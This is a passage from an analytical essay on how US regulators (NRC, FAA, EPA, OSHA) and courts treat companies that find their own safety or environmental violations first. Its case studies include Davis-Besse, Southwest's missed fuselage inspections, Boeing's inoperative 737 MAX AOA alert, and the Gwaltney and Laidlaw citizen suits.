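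So outsiders are sometimes right about problems that the NRC considers worth acting on. The tables do not show how often, because they leave out the number of allegations the agency received. They also contain no information about the exclusion for logged problems. Neither table includes complaints that the NRC turned away because the fault was already in the programme, or shows whether the company had logged any of the faults that do appear.

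### The outsider who cannot see the log

The exclusion is open to an obvious objection. People can attack the follow-up to an entry only if they know that the entry exists and what the company did about it, and those records belong to the company. Suppose a contractor sees a cracked pipe support in January, leaves the site in February and writes to the NRC in March. The letter does not mention follow-up, because the contractor knows of none. If the plant has logged the crack, the rule treats this silence as if the contractor had no quarrel with the plant's response. Yet the contractor may know something that the log lacks, for example that the crack went right through the metal. (People who report software flaws have a similar problem when a company rejects the report because the flaw is already on its private list.)

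The NRC's safeguards partly address this problem. Its inspectors can see the records even if the contractor can't. Staff who receive a complaint in person or by telephone should try to get as much information as possible, which gives them a chance to ask whether the contractor ever saw a repair. If someone whose allegation is under review asks for an interview to explain it better, staff should make every effort to arrange one. They protect the person's identity in the same way whether or not the complaint turns out to be an allegation. A contractor who is unhappy with the response can also write again to challenge the follow-up.

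Dropping the exclusion would take time away from complaints about faults that nobody had logged. Each allegation requires a board meeting, letters and a written evaluation, and many allegations would then be about faults that the company was already repairing.

Still, the safeguards work best for persistent people. The contractor has to learn of the entry before criticising it, and staff do not normally explain why a complaint falls outside the definition. Staff could mostly solve this by adding a sentence or two to the response. They could write that the plant logged the crack on a certain date, judged it minor and plans to repair it in the autumn, and invite the contractor to reply if any of that seems wrong. The NRC could not share some security-related entries, but an entry about a cracked pipe support would rarely be one of them.

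### Licence hearings: Callaway and Byron

An allegation may arrive while the NRC is deciding whether to license a plant. Ideally, the company resolves every substantiated allegation before the decision. If a material allegation remains open, NRC staff must judge whether they can still make the required safety finding, considering how likely the allegation is to be true and how much it would matter. Where possible, they assess open allegations at least 30 working days before the company expects to be ready, and recommend whether any justify delaying or restricting the licence. The directive does not list whether the company knew about the problem first as a factor.

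Opponents of a licence can also argue against it at a hearing. A claim filed there, called a contention, is covered by another formal process, so it is not an allegation and the exclusion for logged problems does not apply. Opponents can therefore use recorded defects as evidence against the plant.

The leading decision is *Union Electric* (ALAB-740, 1983), about the Callaway plant in Missouri. Opponents of the licence had pointed to defects in the plant's construction, and the case came before an appeal board, which at the time reviewed the decisions of the NRC's licensing boards. The legal standard was reasonable assurance that the plant could operate without endangering the public. The appeal board did not require error-free construction, since any project of that size will have some defects. It asked whether the company had fixed the known defects, and whether those defects revealed a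 breakdown in quality assurance, the system of checks on materials and workmanship, large enough to cast doubt on the whole plant.

A company can answer the first question with a prior finding and a verified repair, but these may not help it answer the second. For example, if a builder finds and repairs forty bad welds, all by the same crew, every known defect has been fixed. But the record of those forty welds is also good evidence that somebody should check the crew's other work.

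A long list of defects does not settle the second question in the opponents' favour either, because a strict inspection system will also produce a long list. Their case is stronger if they show that the defects share a cause, or that the faulty work passed the company's checks and somebody later found it by accident. The appeal board upheld the licensing board's decision against Callaway's opponents.

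Commonwealth Edison had more trouble with the second question at its Byron plant in Illinois. In 1984 a licensing board refused the company an operating licence because the board lacked confidence in the quality assurance of the plant's contractors, particularly Hatfield, an electrical contractor. The company was already running a reinspection programme, because the NRC had questioned whether the contractors' quality control inspectors were properly qualified. If they weren't, their approval was little evidence that the work was sound, so work with no recorded defect was as doubtful as the rest.

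The programme rechecked samples of work that these inspectors had accepted, concentrating on their earliest work, when an unqualified inspector would presumably have missed the most. The rechecks revealed discrepancies, but engineers working for the company concluded that none was significant for the plant's design. An appeal board sent the case back so that the licensing board could hear evidence about the programme. The licensing board held a further hearing and authorised the licence before the end of the year.

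Reinspection can answer the second question better than a list of repairs because it covers work in which nobody had found a fault. How well it does so depends on the sample. If 1% of a plant's welds were dangerous, for example, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, so finding none in such a sample is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But if the plant had 20,000 welds, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 200 dangerous ones.

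Byron's sample focused on early work, which should have made it a harsher test than a random sample. A stronger reason for doubt was that the company ran the programme and its own engineers decided which discrepancies mattered. Inspectors also cannot easily re-examine a weld that later construction has buried. The further hearing at least gave the opponents a chance to challenge the programme before the board relied on it.

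### Davis-Besse: warnings that were already in the records

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident even though it had records of the warning signs. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel. In the years before 2002, staff repeatedly recorded deposits of boric acid on the reactor head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Rust-coloured material also clogged filters elsewhere in the containment building. The company attributed the deposits largely to leaking joints above the head, a familiar nuisance, and did not clean the head well enough to see the metal underneath.

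In March 2002, while repairing one of the nozzles that pass through the head, workers found a large cavity beside it. Acid from a cracked nozzle had eaten through the full thickness of the structural steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC's present Enforcement Policy requires that people recognise a problem as a problem before it counts as identified. By that test, the company had identified the boric acid deposits but missed the corrosion, even though it could truthfully have said that it already knew about the acid. The wrong explanation for the deposits made the records less useful, because staff who think they know where a deposit came from will clean it up and stop looking. The NRC also missed the problem, although its inspectors could see the plant's records. It allowed the plant to keep running into February 2002,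 after the date by which it had originally wanted the nozzles inspected.

If a contractor had written to the NRC in 2000 to report boric acid on the reactor head, and today's definition of an allegation had applied, the NRC could have declined to treat the letter as an allegation because the deposits were already in the plant's records. For the letter to qualify, the contractor would have needed to explain what was wrong with the follow-up, for instance that nobody had cleaned the head well enough to inspect it. A contractor who had worked on the head might have known that, but one who had only changed the filters probably would not, even though the rust in the filters was the better clue that steel was corroding somewhere.

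## Aviation: Southwest's missed inspections and Boeing's inoperative cockpit alert

A nuclear operator can get the benefit of an internal finding by entering it in its own corrective action programme. An American airline normally also has to report the finding within one day to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation safety regulator. In return, the FAA will take no action over the violation.

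### The FAA's terms for a voluntary disclosure

The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) sets out the current rules for airlines, repair stations, flight schools and some other certified businesses. An airline that detects an apparent violation must notify the FAA immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The FAA must not already have learned of the violation from another source. The violation must not have been reckless or intentional, and it must not raise a reasonable question about whether the airline is qualified to operate. The airline must have acted immediately, and to the FAA's satisfaction, to stop the conduct that caused the violation. It must also have, or be developing, a plan to prevent a recurrence, which the FAA calls a comprehensive fix. The plan must end with the airline auditing whether the fix worked.

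The airline can disclose a possible violation without being certain that it broke a rule. If the facts later show that it didn't, the FAA closes the case. Otherwise, the airline normally submits a written report within ten business days. The report includes the root causes and how long the violation went undetected. The inspector responsible for the affected part of the airline's operation decides whether to accept the disclosure, and a senior manager in the same FAA office must agree.

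The programme requires an airline to disclose a violation before the FAA learns of it, regardless of who noticed the problem first. If a contractor tells an airline on Monday that it has missed an inspection, the airline can still report the violation on Tuesday. If the contractor calls the FAA on Monday instead, the airline has normally lost its chance, even if its own mechanics found the same gap that afternoon. The FAA also ordinarily rejects a disclosure made during an FAA inspection, in anticipation of one, or in association with an accident. An airline that logged a fault in March and told nobody before an outsider's letter in June, as the chemical plant did, would not benefit from having logged it.

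The FAA can still accept a disclosure if it learned of the violation through the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which airline employees report safety problems, or during an audit that the airline voluntarily ran with the FAA. Without these exceptions, an airline would have a reason to discourage its employees from reporting and to keep the FAA out of its audits.

The requirement to stop at once exists because a missed inspection is usually an oversight only until somebody notices it. If the airline then flies the aircraft again, it does so knowingly and will struggle to call the violation unintentional. Stopping means grounding the aircraft until it is inspected, which can be expensive, so this is probably the condition airlines are most tempted to interpret loosely.

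An airline takes some risk by disclosing a violation. If the FAA rejects the report for failing the conditions, it will investigate the violation and may use the entire report as evidence. It can also reject a disclosure it has already accepted if the airline does not carry out the fix. FAA staff must check whether an inspector has already found, or the airline has already disclosed, a violation with the same root causes. If so, they decide case by case whether the programme covers the repeat.

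If all goes well, the public normally learns nothing, because federal rules protect properly labelled disclosure records from release. An airline might be less willing to report its own violations if competitors and journalists could read the reports. But with the records confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the airline stopped the violation or whether the FAA checked.

The FAA is now trying another approach. Its *Interim Guidance for Accepting a Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026), which runs for a year from 26 May 2026, lets participating airlines manage a disclosure inside their own safety management systems, the formal processes they use to identify and control risks. The five conditions stay the same, but the timetable for the fix now depends on the airline's own risk assessment, in coordination with the inspector. This is closer to the nuclear arrangement, in which the record of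 the problem stays in the company's system. The FAA has at least insisted on access to the airlines' systems, and its inspectors will not sign non-disclosure agreements.

### Southwest keeps flying

The Southwest case began with a September 2004 airworthiness directive, a binding FAA order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. It applied to older Boeing 737s and required airlines to inspect parts of the fuselage for fatigue cracks at least every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000 flights. The danger had been well known since 1988, when an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet and one person died.

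*Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), an interim audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest account of what Southwest and the FAA did. Southwest said it discovered the missed inspections on 14 March 2007. The next day, it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, who supervised oversight of the airline's maintenance. FAA rules required Southwest to ground the 46 affected aircraft and the inspector to make sure it did. Instead, the inspector let them fly and encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it any penalty.

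The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. After formally disclosing the violation, Southwest stated that it was in compliance, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. But the aircraft made 1,451 flights in the eight days after Southwest first told the inspector, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. The auditors found that, after the disclosure, several of the aircraft had repeatedly passed through airports where they could have been inspected.

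When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five of them according to the auditors, or six according to the airline and the FAA. Either way, more than one in ten had cracks. In *Southwest Accused Of Inspection Failures*, a Southwest spokeswoman told CBS News that the cracks were very small and that the inspections were meant to find small cracks. Boeing said the aircraft had never flown in an unsafe condition. But these assurances came after the inspections, and on 15 March nobody could have known how large the cracks were or which aircraft had them.

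By April 2007, the FAA's internal reviews had found that the principal maintenance inspector was complicit in the continued flying, but the agency did not begin enforcement action against Southwest until November. Two other FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in February 2008 the chairman of the House transportation committee, James Oberstar, asked the inspector general to look into it. AIN (2008) reported Oberstar's wider claim that at least 117 Southwest aircraft had flown in violation of the rules, with 47 overdue for fuselage inspections and 70 for rudder control inspections. His committee held a hearing on 3 April, published as *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

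### What the airline paid for

On 6 March 2008, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty. According to Defense Daily, the FAA alleged that the 46 aircraft made 59,791 flights without the required inspections between June 2006 and the discovery in March 2007, and another 1,451 after Southwest knew about the lapse.

The flights after the discovery accounted for all but $200,000 of the penalty, according to Successful Meetings' *Southwest Airlines Charged with Flying Faulty Planes*, which cited the Associated Press. That works out to about $3 for each earlier flight and nearly $6,900 for each later one. An anonymous source told CBS News that the FAA could have asked for up to $36 million, at $25,000 per violation. At that rate, the 1,451 later flights alone would account for almost exactly $36 million, so the maximum also seems to leave out the earlier ones.

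The aircraft were no more dangerous on 15 March than on 13 March. What had changed was that the airline knew about the missed inspections, so the internal finding that Southwest relied on for its defence also made each later flight far more expensive. (The NRC's daily penalties for known violations can have a similar effect.)

The day after the FAA announced the penalty, Southwest's chief executive, Gary Kelly, argued on television that "there was not a safety issue because the problem was found". In the excerpts that Southwest Airlines (2008) released, he said the airline had disclosed the problem voluntarily, agreed a fix with the FAA and carried it out. He described the problem as a gap in documentation and said the airline had reinspected the aircraft within about ten days.

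Much of this was true. Southwest had found the problem itself, told the FAA within about a day, and eventually inspected the aircraft. But finding a missed inspection does not make an aircraft safe, because the airline doesn't know whether it has cracks until it is inspected. Kelly's reply also did not address the inspectors' complaint that the supervisor had allowed the aircraft to keep flying after the disclosure. To answer that, Southwest needed to show that the aircraft had stopped flying.

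Kelly's better argument was that the airline had understood from the FAA's guidance that it was in compliance. A company that reports a violation and follows the responsible official's instructions deserves some sympathy when the same agency fines it a year later. But the sympathy should be limited here, because the grounding rule was clear and the airline had told the FAA that it had inspected or grounded every aircraft when it hadn't.

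The FAA and Southwest settled in March 2009. AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million* reports that the airline agreed to pay $7.5 million in three instalments, and another $7.5 million if it failed to complete 13 safety improvements. These included rewriting all its FAA-approved manuals within a year and giving FAA inspectors better access to its maintenance tracking information. Some of the improvements went beyond FAA regulations. Because half of the possible penalty depended on completing the 13 improvements, Southwest had a strong reason to fix the system that had missed the inspections, in addition to repairing the 46 aircraft.

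### How the programme failed

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between Southwest and the FAA office that oversaw it. One inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without a manager's review. The head of the office did not know how serious the violation was, or that the inspector had let it continue. Southwest's regulatory compliance manager, who ran its compliance with airworthiness directives and its voluntary disclosures, was a former FAA inspector. He had worked under the same principal maintenance inspector and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the FAA.

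The FAA had also accepted several earlier disclosures from Southwest about airworthiness directives, and each disclosure should have come with a comprehensive fix. Yet the airline had violated four directives a total of eight times since December 2006, including five times in 2008. Together, the disclosures were evidence that the fixes were not working, though each one alone could look like good behaviour by an airline that had caught a mistake. The invented radiography firm had the same problem when it found twelve missing surveys but never noticed that nobody was scheduling them.

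The FAA had been warned as early as 2003, when one of the two inspectors raised concerns about Southwest's compliance with directives. In 2006 the inspector began urging a review of the whole system, something the FAA had not done since 1999. The FAA's disclosure programme required only that the agency had not already learned of the particular violation, so these warnings would not have stopped Southwest from disclosing it. But they should have made the FAA much more careful about accepting another promise to fix the problem.

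The inspector who raised the concerns lost his oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint that investigators never substantiated. The head of the office said the principal maintenance inspector had indicated that the complaint came from someone at Southwest. The FAA only transferred the principal inspector to another office.

The FAA defended its disclosure programmes as a way to learn of problems it might not otherwise find. That is plausible, since inspectors cannot read every maintenance record, and the missed inspections at Southwest came to light because the airline reported them. The auditors did not recommend abolishing the programme, but they wanted a second official to review each disclosure and inspectors to check that an airline had carried out its previous fix before accepting a new report of the same violation. The FAA agreed to both changes, and the current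 rules include them. The agency refused to rotate supervisory inspectors between offices, which it estimated would cost at least $12 million a year, and only partly accepted a call for an independent body to investigate FAA employees' safety concerns.

Second-level review would probably have made the Southwest failure less likely, but a second manager who reads the same form won't notice if the airline has wrongly stated that the violation has stopped. Somebody has to check whether the aircraft are grounded. Flight records could have shown whether they were, so this claim was easier to verify than many claims about corrective action.

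### Boeing's alert on the 737 MAX

Ten years later, Boeing found a fault in its new 737 MAX. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the message "AOA DISAGREE" was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but the display software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Most airlines hadn't, so the alert was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet.

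Boeing said in a May 2019 statement that its engineers had discovered the discrepancy in 2017, within several months of the first deliveries. It said several company experts had reviewed the problem and concluded that the missing alert did not adversely affect the aircraft's safety or operation, so the fix could wait until the next planned display software update. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had planned that update for 2020. Boeing also said its senior leaders had not taken part in the review and did not know about the problem until after the Lion Air crash.

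Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing told the FAA only after the crash that its engineers had known about the inoperative alert since 2017. Airlines, including Southwest, a major MAX customer, also learned of it after the crash. Boeing's 6 November bulletin to airlines described the alert as available only on aircraft with the optional indicator. This was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken the limitation for the intended design. In December, a Boeing safety review board confirmed the earlier conclusion that the missing alert was not a safety issue.

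Like Boeing, the FAA considered the fault low risk, though it said earlier communication with airlines would have helped reduce or eliminate possible confusion. Nobody can show that the alert would have saved flight 610. It would only have told the pilots that two sensors disagreed, and they had other signs that something was wrong.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee nevertheless listed the inoperative alert among the factors that contributed to the accident, mainly because of what happened on the aircraft's previous flight, the evening before. That crew had trouble with the same faulty sensor but landed safely. Because no alert appeared, they could not report one, and the mechanics who worked on the aircraft overnight lacked a clue that would have pointed them to the sensor.

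Boeing's review seems to have been too narrow to catch how the missing alert could mislead airlines. If an airline believes that the alert works, a mechanic who sees no report of a disagreement may reasonably assume that the sensors agree. Boeing could have partly corrected the problem at little cost by sending airlines a short notice in 2017, which would have removed that false reassurance even if the software fix had still taken until 2020.

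Boeing also had a compliance problem. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that safety regulations had not required the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX that Boeing built. If so, even a finding that the missing alert was not dangerous would not have entitled Boeing to keep delivering aircraft without it. The House committee that had investigated Southwest also investigated the MAX, and criticised Boeing for knowingly delivering aircraft with the fault and not telling the FAA or its customers.

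Boeing could probably have disclosed the fault voluntarily. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2006), the edition in force when Southwest reported its missed inspections, covered manufacturers as well as airlines. By 2017, manufacturers had their own programme, under the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016). It applies to apparent noncompliance with the regulations, so a company that decides a fault is harmless may still have something to disclose. But a company that asks only whether the fault is dangerous may never consider disclosure.

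Southwest promptly told the FAA about its missed inspections but failed to stop the violation. It could therefore answer a charge that it had hidden the missed inspections, but it could not claim to have corrected them when it said it had. Boeing had a weaker reply on both points. Its 2017 review proved that it knew about the alert fault, yet for more than a year it neither told the FAA nor corrected the aircraft. The only reason in the review for waiting was Boeing's own opinion that the fault did not matter, and neither the FAA nor the airlines could challenge that opinion because they did not know about the fault.

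## US environmental and workplace law: who must find the violation first

Under its 2000 policy on self-policing, usually called the Audit Policy, the EPA will waive much of a company's fine for a violation the company found itself, but only if the company reports it before the agency is likely to learn of it some other way. This timing rule is much like the FAA's. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, adopted its own policy the same year, but it lets an employer avoid a citation without reporting anything.

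### Nine conditions for a lower fine

The EPA generally divides a civil penalty into two parts. One recovers the economic benefit, the money the company gained by not complying. The other, the gravity-based penalty, is the punishment. A company that meets all nine conditions of the policy pays no gravity-based penalty, and a company that meets all but the first pays a quarter of it. In both cases the EPA can still collect the economic benefit, though it may waive an insignificant amount. If it never collected this part, a company could save money by putting off pollution controls that its competitors bought on time.

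Suppose the chemical plant's faulty valve leaked a pollutant into a river, in breach of the plant's permit. The normal penalty is $100,000, including the $30,000 the plant saved by buying cheaper valves. The plant would pay $30,000 if it met all nine conditions and $47,500 if it missed only the first. If it missed any other, it could owe the full $100,000.

The plant found the fault on 10 March, replaced the valve on 12 April and told nobody before the former employee's letter in June.

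| Condition | What the company must do | The chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systematic discovery | Find the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system | Meets it if the inspector's check belonged to such a system |
| 2. Voluntary discovery | Find it through a check that no law, permit or order required | Fails if its permit required the check |
| 3. Prompt disclosure | Tell the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery | Fails |
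| 4. Independent discovery and disclosure | Find and disclose it before an inspection, a complaint or certain other events | Fails, because the letter came first |
| 5. Correction and remediation | Correct it, normally within 60 days, certify this in writing and remedy any harm | Replaced the valve in time but certified nothing |
| 6. Preventing recurrence | Agree in writing to take preventive steps | Fails |
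| 7. No repeat violation | Have no closely related violation at the site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five | Meets it if its record is clean |
| 8. No excluded violation | Have caused no serious harm or imminent and substantial danger, and broken no order or consent agreement | Depends on the leak |
| 9. Cooperation | Give the EPA the information it needs and hide nothing | Can still meet it |

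The plant found the fault and fixed it in 33 days, but it does not qualify for a reduced penalty. It could probably have saved at least half of the penalty if it had done the same work and also written to the EPA by 31 March, supplied a certificate and promised to stop buying the wrong alloy.

The second condition denies credit for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. For example, a factory whose permit requires a continuous emissions monitor gets no credit for violations the monitor detects. This makes sense if the aim is to encourage extra checks, but it means the policy offers least to the most heavily regulated companies, because the law already requires many of their checks. The condition applies only to how the company found the violation, so a company can still get credit for a violation that it was legally required to report once it knew.

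The 21 days start once any director, employee or agent of the facility has reasonable grounds to think that it may have broken a rule. The EPA judges this by what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, not by what the employee actually thought. The NRC requires the finder to recognise the problem, so an inspector who logs a dripping valve as "stiff, lubricated" may have found nothing under the NRC's test but still have started the EPA's 21 days. A company can therefore lose credit under the Audit Policy because its internal finding came too long before its disclosure. For this reason, the EPA advises companies that are unsure whether they have broken a rule to disclose anyway and let the regulator decide.

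### Losing the race to an outsider

Under the fourth condition, a company must both discover and disclose the violation before a federal, state or local agency begins an inspection, investigation or information request. It must also do so before a citizen gives notice of intent to sue, a third party complains, or a whistleblower employee reports the violation to the government. An informal complaint counts, such as a letter from a citizens' group to the EPA. The company also loses credit if a regulator was about to discover the violation.

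The 21 days are therefore a maximum, and an outside report can end the period sooner. Suppose an engineer finds a violation on 1 March, a colleague telephones the EPA about it on 5 March, and the company's lawyers have a disclosure ready by 10 March. The company meets the third condition with twelve days to spare but is too late under the fourth.

It may not know that it is too late, either. If a company discloses a violation in good faith without knowing that the EPA has already opened a civil investigation of the site, the agency can still reduce the penalty. The policy contains no matching exception for a whistleblower the company has not heard about. In the example, the lawyers would send their letter on 10 March believing they were first. (The EPA can still take their good faith into account under its other penalty policies.)

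This seems harsh on a company that was honest and reasonably quick. The EPA explains that companies should take the initiative rather than wait for signs that somebody is about to complain. It also forgoes penalties largely in exchange for information, so it has less reason to do so when a whistleblower has just supplied that information. That argument has limits, because the colleague who telephoned may know that the outflow pipe is discharging something it shouldn't, while the company knows why, for how long and whether its other pipes do the same.

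A company can also miss the deadline because of what the whistleblower knew. If a fitter notices a violation on 1 March, says nothing at work and writes to the EPA on 30 March, the fitter's knowledge arguably started the 21-day period, which would have ended before any manager heard of the problem. A company's best protection is to make it easy for the fitter to tell a supervisor. The EPA's definition of a compliance management system includes a way for employees to report violations without fear of retaliation, so a company that lacks one is unlikely to meet the first condition through such a system.

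After an outside report about one site, a company may still get credit at its others. After the June letter, the chemical company could check its other plants for valves in the same alloy and disclose what it found. The NRC expects roughly the same search for the extent of condition, but the EPA also offers a financial reward for it. The EPA will usually allow more than 21 days for an audit of several sites if it has agreed to the scope and timing in advance. But if the EPA has already sent the company a broad request for information covering all its plants, it will generally refuse credit at all of them.

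### Why the second disclosure is worth less

The Audit Policy's bar on repeat violations addresses the weakness that Southwest's string of disclosures exposed in the FAA's programme. A violation for which the company has already received a reduced penalty counts as an earlier violation, so a company can get credit for a given type of failure only about once every three years at a site. The three years run from the date the government or a third party notified the company of the violation, regardless of when the violation took place.

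A strict limit of this kind is easier to apply than a judgment about whether an earlier fix was sincere, but it counts only violations that reached the authorities or a court. Suppose two companies each have a leaking tank in 2024 and another in 2026. The first disclosed its 2024 leak, received a penalty reduction and is now ineligible for another. The second repaired its 2024 leak and told nobody, so it can present the 2026 leak as its first, even though it is the less deserving company. The EPA might still learn about the earlier leak when it asks for information under the cooperation condition.

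The bar extends to any "closely related" violation, and the policy does not define the term. A company that disclosed a late report on one chemical in 2024 and a late report on another in 2026 will argue that the mistakes are unrelated. The EPA could argue that both came from the company's failure to track its reporting deadlines. As with NRC identification credit, a narrow definition of the problem favours the company. Here it both reduces the failure the company has to explain and improves its chance of getting credit for the next one.

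### The workplace policy: no duty to tell anyone

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the federal agency that inspects workplaces and issues citations, which are formal accusations that usually come with a proposed fine. Under its final policy on the *Treatment of Voluntary Employer Safety and Health Self-Audits* (2000), OSHA will not issue a citation for a violation that the employer found in a voluntary self-audit and corrected before an inspection began, provided the employer also took appropriate steps to prevent it from recurring. If a related accident, illness or injury led to the inspection, the employer must have corrected the violation before that event.

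An employer can get this benefit without telling OSHA about the violation, and a worker's complaint does not cancel it. If the chemical plant's valve had endangered workers and the former employee had written to OSHA, the June letter would have come too late to matter, because the plant had replaced the valve in April. Even an employer that hears about a complaint and makes a proper repair the day before the inspector arrives seems to qualify.

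If the valve scalds a worker in the last week of March, the plant loses this protection because the accident came before the repair. OSHA can then issue a citation if the accident leads to an inspection, even though the plant logged the fault first.

Employers asked OSHA to also spare companies that had only begun or planned a repair. The agency refused because workers would still be exposed to the hazard. But if an employer is correcting the hazard promptly and protecting workers in the meantime, OSHA will not use the audit report to show that the violation was wilful, and it may lower the penalty by up to 25% for good faith. The good-faith provision does not apply to repeat violations.

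Without that promise, an audit report could easily be used against the employer that wrote it. OSHA normally has to prove that the employer knew of the cited condition, and a report describing the hazard is strong evidence of that. The agency therefore does not routinely ask for these reports at the start of an inspection or use them to decide where to look. It may still ask for the relevant parts if it has independent reason to believe a particular hazard exists, for instance after a fatal accident.

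To qualify, an audit must be systematic, documented at the time, and carried out or supervised by somebody competent to recognise the hazards. A mechanic's passing remark does not qualify, so it does not protect the employer against a charge of wilfulness. The employer may not need that protection if the repair is finished, because OSHA says it normally does not cite a violation that the employer has corrected in time and taken steps to prevent from recurring, however it was found.

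OSHA thus accepts roughly the everyday version of the prior-finding defence, that the company found the problem and fixed it, while the EPA also requires the company to have reported it to the agency. The difference probably reflects what each agency most needs. Repairing a saw's guard protects the people who use the saw whether or not a regulator knows about it. Pollution that has already left the site may still need cleaning up, and the people downstream cannot ask for that if nobody tells them.

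Workers may also want to know about hazards that no longer exist. Two union representatives asked OSHA to withhold good-faith credit from employers who kept audit results from their employees. OSHA agreed that sharing results was good for safety but declined to require it, because it thought a policy statement was the wrong place to change employers' legal duties and extra conditions might discourage employers. As a result, a worker who breathed solvent fumes for three months may never learn that the company's own audit found the leak, and an employer can show an inspector only its favorable audits.

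### Both policies in 2026

Both policies appear to still be in force. In June 2026 the EPA still offered the Audit Policy on its website, with the same nine conditions and the same reductions. Under guidance from EPA (2021), companies must now make most disclosures through an online system that processes some routine ones automatically. OSHA's policy was on its website in August 2026 with no notice of withdrawal. Neither policy gives companies a legal right to leniency, and the EPA says it may revise its policy without public notice.

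The EPA's leaders have become more supportive of self-disclosure. In December 2025 the acting head of its enforcement office issued a memo, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025), that made quick compliance the guiding principle of civil enforcement. According to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025), the memo tells staff to resolve violations promptly, partly through incentives for voluntary audits and self-disclosure. By March 2026 another law firm's article, Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*, was encouraging companies in Tennessee to disclose violations while this approach lasted.

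The Pritzlaff memo may have weakened the checks on companies that promise to improve. Mondaq's *EPA Enforcement In 2026 Expected To Be Heavily Influenced By Pritzlaff Memo* reports that it suspended the use of both third-party audits and enhanced public reporting of compliance data in settlements. In *Trump EPA Preaches 'Compliance First.' Does That Mean Enforcement Last?* (Bogardus, 2025), former EPA officials say the memo could keep staff from stopping repeat offenders. The memo allows immediate formal enforcement against knowing and repetitive violations only where they suggest a lack of internal controls and "complete disregard of law". The Audit Policy is much stricter and ends leniency at the second closely related violation.

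### Suing over a violation that has stopped

The EPA's leniency does not bind the people who live downstream. The Audit Policy is for settlement talks between the agency and the company, and says it should not be used at a hearing or trial. Under the Clean Water Act, people harmed by illegal discharges can sue the polluter themselves after giving 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the EPA. A court can order the polluter to comply and to pay penalties to the US Treasury.

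In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court decided whether such a suit can go ahead after the violations have ended. Gwaltney ran a meatpacking plant in Virginia that repeatedly exceeded its permit limits between 1981 and 1984. It installed better chlorination equipment in March 1982, and its last recorded chlorine violation was that October. It installed a better wastewater treatment system in October 1983, and its last recorded nitrogen violation was in May 1984. Two environmental groups sued in June 1984.

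The Act lets citizens sue anyone "alleged to be in violation". Relying partly on the present tense, the Court held that citizens cannot sue over wholly past violations. The 60 days' notice supported this reading, since it gives the polluter a chance to comply and so make a suit unnecessary. Giving that chance would have little point if plaintiffs could sue over the old violations anyway. But plaintiffs can still sue if they allege in good faith that the violations are continuous or intermittent, and the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test.

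When the case returned to it, the court of appeals treated each pollutant separately. It upheld the penalty for the nitrogen violations because they were recent enough and likely enough to recur. It removed the penalty for the chlorine violations, which made up most of the original total of about $1.3 million, because those violations had ended long before the suit. If the court had defined the problem as a plant that could not treat its own waste, Gwaltney might have paid for both.

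Under *Gwaltney*, it makes no difference who found the violation. A polluter that learns of a leak from the plaintiffs' notice and permanently repairs it within the 60-day notice period can defeat the suit, just like one that found the leak itself a year earlier. An earlier internal finding helps only because it lets the company stop the leak sooner. Even if the citizen suit fails, the EPA can still seek penalties for past violations. The rule also does not apply to every environmental law. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to allow citizen suits over past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them.

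A polluter that stops only after being sued is in a weaker position. *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000) was about a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina that exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The plaintiffs sued in June 1992. By 1997, when the trial judge set a penalty of $405,800, the company had been in substantial compliance for several years. The court of appeals held that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

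The Supreme Court reversed that decision. If a polluter could end a case by stopping its violations, it could resume them once the court dismissed the suit. A company that stops voluntarily must therefore show that it is "absolutely clear" that the violations could not reasonably be expected to recur. Laidlaw had also closed the site in 1999, but the parties disputed how that affected the prospect of future violations, so the Court left the question to the lower courts. The Court added that a penalty can still deter future violations after a company has returned to compliance.

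The burden of proof therefore depends on whether the violation stopped before or after the suit was filed. Suppose people downstream of the chemical plant sue on 1 August. If the plant had replaced the valve in April, the plaintiffs need a good-faith basis for alleging that the violation is continuing or likely to recur, and they must prove it at trial. If the plant made the same repair in September, it must prove that another leak cannot reasonably be expected, and any doubt about the repair counts against it.

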